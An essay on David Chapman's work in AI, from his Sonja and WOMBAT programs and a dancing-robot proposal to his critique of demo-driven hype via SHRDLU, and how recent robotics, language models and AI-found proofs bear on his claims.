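Sonja, the thesis program, kept Pengi's general design and added the ability to take advice. Its central network had about 7,000 gates, and the whole system, including the game, had about 12,000 lines of code. Chapman admits that Sonja never runs away, doesn't dodge fireballs, and never notices monsters behind it. He kept a file of several dozen improvements, each of which would take him between half an hour and a few hours, but he thought that making them would be fun and teach him little.

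Before building Sonja, Chapman had expected the part that chooses between actions to be the most complicated. It turned out to be easy "once you know what's in front of you", and perception was the harder problem. Yet Sonja mostly bypasses perception, because its visual system reads the positions and types of objects directly from the game's data. Chapman called this a serious concern. He also warned that designing such systems by hand would probably become infeasible as they grew.

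He had already tried to get a machine to do some of that work. In 1987 he wrote WOMBAT, which was supposed to learn a simple game in which robots chase the player around a grid. It combined looking ahead through possible moves with a neural network that learned to predict how a game would turn out. He ran the network on a Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer, and after an hour WOMBAT was playing no better than chance. A related program by Michael Mozer, which learned from thousands of an expert's moves, had needed several hundred thousand training trials before it played at all well. Chapman estimated that WOMBAT would need at least ten times as many, which meant test runs lasting days, and he gave up.

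The learning method was better than this result suggests. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used the same combination of techniques, a neural network trained on the differences between its successive predictions, in TD-Gammon. The program learned to play backgammon nearly as well as the best humans by playing a very large number of games against itself.

### "Robots That Dance"

Around 1990, Chapman wrote a proposal for a robot that could dance to rock and roll with a partner, in the loose way people dance at parties. He says on Meaningness that the project would make his own side act on its rhetoric. He and others had been claiming that ordinary activity is continuous, social and bodily, while testing their ideas on video games. Dancing has no goal or right answer. It requires two people to respond to each other, but without language, which made it simpler than most social activities.

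The robot would need to detect the beat and whether its partner's movements were, for example, sinuous or frenetic. It would not need to recognize objects or measure its partner's position exactly. Chapman suggested that an internal rhythm locked to the music could represent time, in place of stored statements about it.

He also wanted the robot to have light plastic limbs that bend. Industrial robots are rigid so that engineers can control their positions precisely, but a dancer doesn't need that precision. Rigid arms are also heavy, use a lot of power, and would be extremely dangerous on a dance floor. Sensors could measure how the plastic limbs bend and give the robot something like a feeling of its own movements. If balance proved too difficult, he was willing to fix the robot to a stand.

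Above all, the robot would learn by imitation. When its partner made a new move, the robot would try it, get it wrong, and improve by noticing how the attempt felt. Chapman thought people learn most things this way, and that it works because the learner resembles the teacher. A computer would therefore have to act human enough for people to accept it as a pupil. Dancing seemed limited enough for a robot to manage this, provided people enjoyed dancing with it.

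Chapman acknowledged that a robot that didn't live the rest of a human life would miss much of what dancers' gestures allude to, and that its success would be hard to measure. He suggested an easier version, a robot with one or two arms that copied gestures. In a note added in 2016, he wrote that Brooks's later Cog project did "precisely this". He suspects his proposal influenced it, but he never asked Brooks.

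### Why he stopped

In the texts of 1990, Chapman describes obstacles but doesn't say he is about to leave. In the thesis he says that hand design won't scale, so machines must learn skills, and that his own attempt at this failed, partly because the runs were too slow. He still hopes to repeat the experiments with a better learning method. In the proposal he says that a dancing robot would take five to ten years and that "my attention span is about a year". He adds that perhaps only MIT had the resources for it. Still, he says he is passionate about the idea and intends to find out what it would need.

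Chapman explained his departure later. In 2016 he told Nautilus that programming by hand had seemed infeasible for anything harder than a video game, and that shortly after writing the proposal, he and Agre realized they could not yet turn their ideas about learning into working programs. There wasn't enough computing power for a flexible robot to learn to control its own body. Four months earlier, in his new preface to the proposal, he had put it differently, calling the project "probably premature" but saying he thought others had neglected most of its ideas because they were so far from the mainstream, not because they were too difficult.

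Chapman's technical reasons are credible, since he was already complaining about hand design and slow learning in 1990. They don't fully explain his departure, because Brooks faced the same obstacles and went on to build Cog. The remark about Chapman's attention span, which doesn't come up in the *Nautilus* interview, better explains why he in particular left.

Agre also left computing, and became a social scientist. Chapman had stopped because he could not build the next program, but Agre says he felt he had said everything he had to say by means of programs, and he had come to doubt that they were the best way to make the argument. He recalls that when he tried to explain his ideas to colleagues, they told him to write a program that solved problems better than anyone else's, and then everybody would believe him. He thought this was wrong, because a field also needs room for criticism that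 doesn't come with a new system. He writes that denying that people live by planning was "just short of unintelligible" to his colleagues, since they could stretch the word "plan" to cover any orderly behaviour.

The philosopher Jethro Masis took the doubt further in December 2025, arguing that Heidegger's ideas cannot be programmed at all. Agre's experience lends this some support, since Heidegger's writing began to make sense to him only when he stopped reading it as the specification of a mechanism. Pengi, too, has purposes only in the sense that Chapman wired them in. He decided which bees count as enemies and why the penguin should avoid them. Still, an idea can guide a program's design even if the program doesn't reproduce it. Heidegger and Dreyfus gave Chapman and Agre a reason to look for structure in the situation instead of in a plan, and the resulting program handled a fast, partly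 random game.

### Robots since 2016

In 2016 Chapman told *Nautilus* that dancing and making breakfast were both well beyond the state of the art. That is no longer true of dancing a set routine. At Chinese state television's Spring Festival Gala in January 2025, sixteen Unitree humanoid robots twirled handkerchiefs in a folk dance with human dancers. Engineers commonly produce such performances by recording a person's movements, mapping them onto the robot's joints, and training a controller in simulation until the robot can follow the recording without falling over.

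This is a kind of imitation, and it relies on computing power that Chapman didn't have. But he said that dancing has no right answer, and here the recording supplies one. A controller trained only to follow the recording isn't trained to change the dance when the person alongside does something new. Engineers have solved the balance problem, which he was ready to avoid by using a stand, but these performances don't include the interaction between partners that led him to choose dance.

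Household robots have come nearer to Chapman's idea of learning from people. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though not always successfully. They had learned partly from examples of people steering robots through such chores. In October 2025 another company, 1X, began taking orders for NEO, a home robot that weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft covering and tendon-driven joints, which make it much closer to the light, yielding robot Chapman imagined than to an industrial arm. 1X planned to have an employee guide NEO remotely through chores it had not yet learned. A person who teaches a robot this way moves its limbs, whereas Chapman's robot was supposed to watch its partner and work out the move with its own body.

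## From SHRDLU to language models: Chapman's warning about hype

Chapman thinks demonstrations have misled AI researchers as well as their audiences. A robot that can only follow one recorded dance, for example, may look far more capable than it is. His main example is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd finished in 1970 for his doctorate at MIT. In the 2018 essay on Meaningness, Chapman calls Winograd's published conversation with it "perhaps the most spectacular AI demo of all time".

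### Winograd's table of blocks

When a person typed sentences in English, SHRDLU typed replies and moved simulated blocks and pyramids around a table on a television screen. Winograd (1973) goes through one conversation line by line in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*. When the person asked for a big red block, SHRDLU first moved a green one off the top of it. There were three pyramids, so when the person mentioned "the pyramid", SHRDLU replied that it didn't understand which one the person meant. The person then defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU built one on request.

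SHRDLU had a parser for grammar, routines that worked out what words could refer to, and a deductive system that answered questions and planned moves from a list of facts such as "B1 is a block". Winograd's main aim was to make these parts work together. The grammar of "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" allows two readings. The pyramid could already be on a block and need to go into the box, or the block could already be in the box and need the pyramid on top. No blue pyramid was on a block at the time, so SHRDLU put the pyramid on the block that was already in the box.

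SHRDLU also kept a record of each goal and the smaller goals that served it. When asked "why", it reported the goal one level up, and when asked "how", it listed the steps one level down. The person asked why it had cleared off a cube, then asked why twice more. The last answer was "because you asked me to", since the record had no higher goal.

Winograd deliberately kept the simulated world tiny. He thought a person's use of language couldn't be separated from the rest of what they know, and that giving a program all of that knowledge was hopeless for the time being, so he gave SHRDLU detailed knowledge of one table. The conversation shows the limits. When the person asked whether one pyramid could support another, SHRDLU replied that it didn't know, because it had looked for an example on the table and found none. When the person told it to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed.

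Winograd also warned that a program's output can be deceptive, because a programmer can pick a problem that some simple special-purpose trick will solve. His examples were ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist largely by rearranging the user's own words, and STUDENT, which solved algebra problems stated in English. Eighteen years later, in the Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), he made his own program, SHRDLU, sound more like these. He recalled that he had worked through the famous dialogue "line by line", and that a question close to one in the dialogue would probably have got an answer. He said that the pressure in AI was to have something to demo, and that he never tried to make SHRDLU into something he could hand to another person to use.

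By 1986 Winograd had also changed his mind about what SHRDLU showed. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, written with the Chilean philosopher Fernando Flores, he argued that the program only appeared to understand. Chapman reads the book as giving strong reasons to think computers can't understand natural language even in principle, "at least not using GOFAI methods". A participant in the forum discussion *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* says Winograd changed his mind a few years after SHRDLU, when he met Flores and came across Dreyfus's criticism of cognitivism. In a later essay, *Thinking machines*, Winograd blamed the field's difficulties on its "patchwork rationalism" rather than on any detail of its circuits or logic.

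The interview is better evidence than the book because it describes how Winograd prepared the demonstration. The book reinterprets an old program in light of a philosophy Winograd adopted later, and someone who still held the old philosophy could read the same dialogue and disagree with the book's interpretation.

Chapman himself may have been a little fooled by SHRDLU. In 2018 he wrote that its apparent grasp of language "bests" that of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. But he was judging SHRDLU by a conversation that Winograd had polished, while the other products had to answer whatever millions of strangers asked.

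### The dishwasher

Chapman explains the mistake with an imaginary 1950s television advertisement for a fully automatic dishwasher. A mother grimaces at a pile of dirty dishes, and after a quick cut she is smiling at a clean stack. The machine is a box that sprays hot water. It gets glasses shinier than Chapman can, but it is useless for any other chore. A viewer who has never seen a dishwasher might instead picture a robot with two arms standing at the sink. Such a robot could surely vacuum the floor and change the baby too, so the viewer would expect those next.

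The advertisement also leaves out the loading. Picking up greasy plates that lie at odd angles would be the hardest part of the job for a robot, but people do it so easily that viewers don't notice the machine can't. With SHRDLU, Winograd did the equivalent of loading when he chose the blocks and the questions and wrote the dictionary.

So a demonstration is good evidence about the case it shows, and about other cases only if the same method would work there. The field's name makes this easy to forget. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) complains in *Artificial Intelligence* that people use the term as if it referred to one coherent set of technologies, when it doesn't. Anyone who credits a success to "AI" in general will naturally expect "AI" to succeed at the next task.

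Chapman's rule is sound, but it doesn't predict how well an unexplained program will do elsewhere. He admits that his doubts about deep learning (neural networks with many layers) rest mainly on "guesses" about how the systems work.

### Six sources of standards

Spectacle is one of six sources from which, in Chapman's account, AI borrows its standards of progress.

| Source | What counts as success | Chapman's worry about AI |
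|---|---|---|
| Science | New truths and explanations that survive testing | Papers rarely include a hypothesis or an experiment |
| Engineering | Practical value from well-understood methods | Researchers understand few of their methods well |
| Mathematics | Interesting proofs | The proof may concern a program too slow for any possible computer |
| Philosophy | Convincing arguments on interesting questions | Researchers set out to prove what they already believe |
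| Design | Something useful that people like | Researchers abandon the messy problem for a tidy one |
| Spectacle | Excitement that moves people to act | Audiences infer too much |

The same program can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. Suppose a new program translates Mandarin into English better than any before it, and nobody knows why. It succeeds as design because its users are delighted. An engineer would hesitate to rely on it because it might stop working for equally unknown reasons, and a scientist would learn almost nothing from it. A mathematician might prove that its training procedure eventually reaches the right answer, but Chapman gives such a proof no weight as AI research if 10¹⁰⁰ processors would still be far from the answer after a trillion years. Because these kinds of success can't be measured in a common unit, he thinks people have to judge each project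 separately and will go on disagreeing.

In his harshest criticism, Chapman judges AI research by the standards of science. He says a typical paper reports what percentage a certain kind of program got right on a certain kind of task, which is a fact but doesn't test any idea. To turn the Mandarin result into an experiment, the researchers would need a hypothesis, for example, that the improvement comes from the program's new design. They would also need a control, such as the old design trained on the same data for the same time. If the old design did just as well, the hypothesis would be false. The researchers would also have to vary the program and the task to see where any advantage disappears.

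Chapman acknowledges that some researchers do this, but he thinks competition over benchmarks (standard tests with a published score) rewards tinkering instead. He compares AI with social psychology, where many celebrated findings failed when other people repeated the experiments, and he expects that many AI results are false too. Chapman asks for evidence but offers little of his own in the essay. He says that many of the most hyped breakthroughs lack the most obvious controls, but leaves the examples to later posts. A week later, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt posted *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, and Chapman added a note recommending it for its detailed examples.

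### "Works like a brain"

Chapman thinks AI researchers' talk about brains repeats their old carelessness about the word "knowledge". Artificial neural networks descend from a simplified model of the nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. Neuroscientists have since learned that real neurons are much more complicated, but AI researchers instead changed the model to make it compute better. The usual training method, backpropagation, works backwards from the errors in a network's output to adjust its internal weights. Chapman says it doesn't seem biologically plausible, though nobody can rule it out.

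He finds that senior researchers know all this and still talk as if the networks worked much like brains. The comparison lets them promise human-like intelligence and excuses them from explaining anything, since nobody can explain brains either. He mocks this with an invented exchange in which a researcher says that a neural network can perform any computation, as a brain can, and a sceptic answers, "So can my phone."

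In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) write that researchers often draw conclusions about the mind and brain from how closely a model's performance approximates human behaviour or brain activity. Chapman's dishwasher example shows why this inference can fail, because a dishwasher and a person both produce clean plates but by completely different processes.

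The dishwasher also shows where his parallel fails. Symbolic programs were supposed to prove a theory of mind, and they often had little other use. If a program's "knowledge" was only a labelled graph, it was no longer evidence for that theory. A neural network can still be useful, for example for translating a letter, even if it works nothing like a brain.

### From curiosity to opposition

In 2016 Chapman was still open-minded about deep learning. He told Nautilus that it had achieved "some spectacular recent successes" and that it would be fascinating to learn its scope and limits. His one reservation was that it needed enormous amounts of data, whereas people often learn from a single example.

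Two years later he believed there was "significantly less" to the demonstrations than there appeared to be. He didn't think machine learning research was leading to general-purpose household robots, any more than dishwashers had. He expected a steady supply of software that saves mental effort, much like the kitchen appliances that followed the dishwasher.

*Better without AI* came out in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT, and has a more technical companion, *Gradient Dissent*. *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2* (Arnold and Chapman, 2024) is an audio reading of a chapter from the companion. Its notes describe neural networks as expensive, deceptive, "unfixably unreliable" and "inherently limited in capabilities". Chapman writes on his home page that promises of an AI utopia "lack any specific substance".

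Chapman's main book, *Better without AI*, is about what he calls "moderate apocalypses", disasters up to the scale of history's worst wars. He thinks people have neglected these and focused instead on human extinction or unfair treatment of individuals. In one scenario, companies tune text generators to hold people's attention, and the output provokes political action that ends in a world war. In another, institutions let AI make decisions that nobody understands, and people either become helpless or revolt and wreck systems they need to survive. He proposes seven kinds of action that ordinary readers can take, and wants the law to treat machine-generated content as a hazard to consumers.

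A technology can be both oversold and a threat to civilization when the harm comes from misplaced trust. An agency that believes the advertising will use a program to decide who gets a loan or a prison sentence, and the less reliable the program is, the more people it will hurt. A program can also provoke crowds without understanding politics.

They fit less well when Chapman discusses how powerful the technology is. In 2018 he expected mental appliances, but the blurb of *Better without AI* says that ChatGPT has shown that "powerful AI is here now". He had apparently come to think neural networks could do more than he had expected, while still believing that people understood them badly. The two views are consistent, and the book's introduction comes close to stating both when it says the danger lies in combining startling power with ignorance of how the systems work.

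His case for shutting AI down is weaker. He argues that people have written a few dozen reasonably plausible scenarios that end badly and none that end well. But many of the people who wrote them were looking for dangers, so they would have written mostly bad scenarios whatever the real odds.

### Lookup tables and proofs

Chapman's most specific suspicion about neural networks was about translation. In 2018 he asked whether researchers were making progress on learning to translate Mandarin, or only on "storing n-gram pairs in a lookup table". An n-gram is a run of *n* words. A network that only stored such pairs would match short runs in one language with short runs in the other and string the results together, which an ordinary table could do more efficiently and reliably.

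A table of whole sentences would be too large to store. A vocabulary of ten thousand words makes 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings, and even if nearly all of them are nonsense, far too many remain. A table of short phrases is feasible, but it fails when the right word depends on knowledge of the world. In one of Winograd's examples, Sam and Bill want to take the girls to the movies, but "they" have no money. Readers take "they" to be Sam and Bill, because the person who invites usually pays. A French translator has to choose between *ils* for the men and *elles* for the girls, and the words next to the pronoun don't show which is right. Current language models routinely get such sentences right, including newly invented ones.

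This success also counts against Chapman's more general warning about premature formalization, or swapping a messy problem for a tidy one too soon. He had offered translation as a typical nebulous problem, one that nobody can state exactly. Yet language models gained the ability to translate from training largely on an exact problem, predicting the next piece of a text.

The mathematical results of November 2026 are harder still to explain as retrieval, because nobody had written the proofs before. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer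 checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Three days after the release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

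A proof that passes the checker is correct however anyone found it, so it doesn't matter here that outsiders can't see how the program works. It is still fair to ask how much of the work people did. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematics is also very different from housework. The proofs refute the idea that the program is a lookup table, but they are poor evidence about work that has no checker. Robots that already tidy unfamiliar kitchens, with some failures, are better evidence against Chapman's doubts about housework.

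### Explanation and practical use

Chapman's view on explanation has held up better. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, was shifting from trying to explain them fully to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. It was making better progress on translating a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already used tools that do this as a basis for monitoring its models, though the team didn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

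The company whose model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis can't fully explain how the model works. This supports Chapman's complaint of ignorance and, with it, the central worry of *Better without AI*. It doesn't support his 2018 remark that the field sometimes seemed to resist explanations, because this team tried to explain its model and found it hard. The technology also advanced this far without the understanding he wanted. By his standards, that is progress in design and perhaps in engineering, but much less in science.

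He also asked whether better benchmark scores reliably lead to better results in practice. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured something close to this in programmers' work, as MIT Sloan (September 2026) reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

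This fits the dishwasher example, because writing code is the part people see in a demonstration, and somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and get it to users. It differs slightly from the gap Chapman described, since the programmers were doing real work rather than taking a test. A 30% rise in releases is also a substantial practical gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the systems are mostly show.

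### Forecasts and the hype cycle

Chapman says that AI goes through a "perennial hype cycle", in which spectacular demonstrations raise expectations, the programs disappoint, and the funding disappears. AI's early history fits this description. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that, apart from the brief success of expert systems, AI's history up to the early 2000s was mainly one of disappointment, as methods that impressed people on toy problems failed to scale up.

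The best-known forecast of the period came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field. In 1958 they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Neither happened by 1968, but computers did both decades later. A computer beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AI has now proved theorems more important than the prediction required.

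Sceptics have a poor record as well. Elaine Rich was wrong about neural networks in 1983, and Chapman's lookup table was out of date within a few years. Anyone who read his essay in 2018 and used the hype cycle to predict that neural networks would stall, as symbolic AI had, would have been wrong. The hype cycle also explains less of the 1980s bust than he suggests, because the bust had commercial causes. By Chapman's own estimate, enthusiasm for SHRDLU had already lasted fifteen years by then, and customers stopped buying expert systems.
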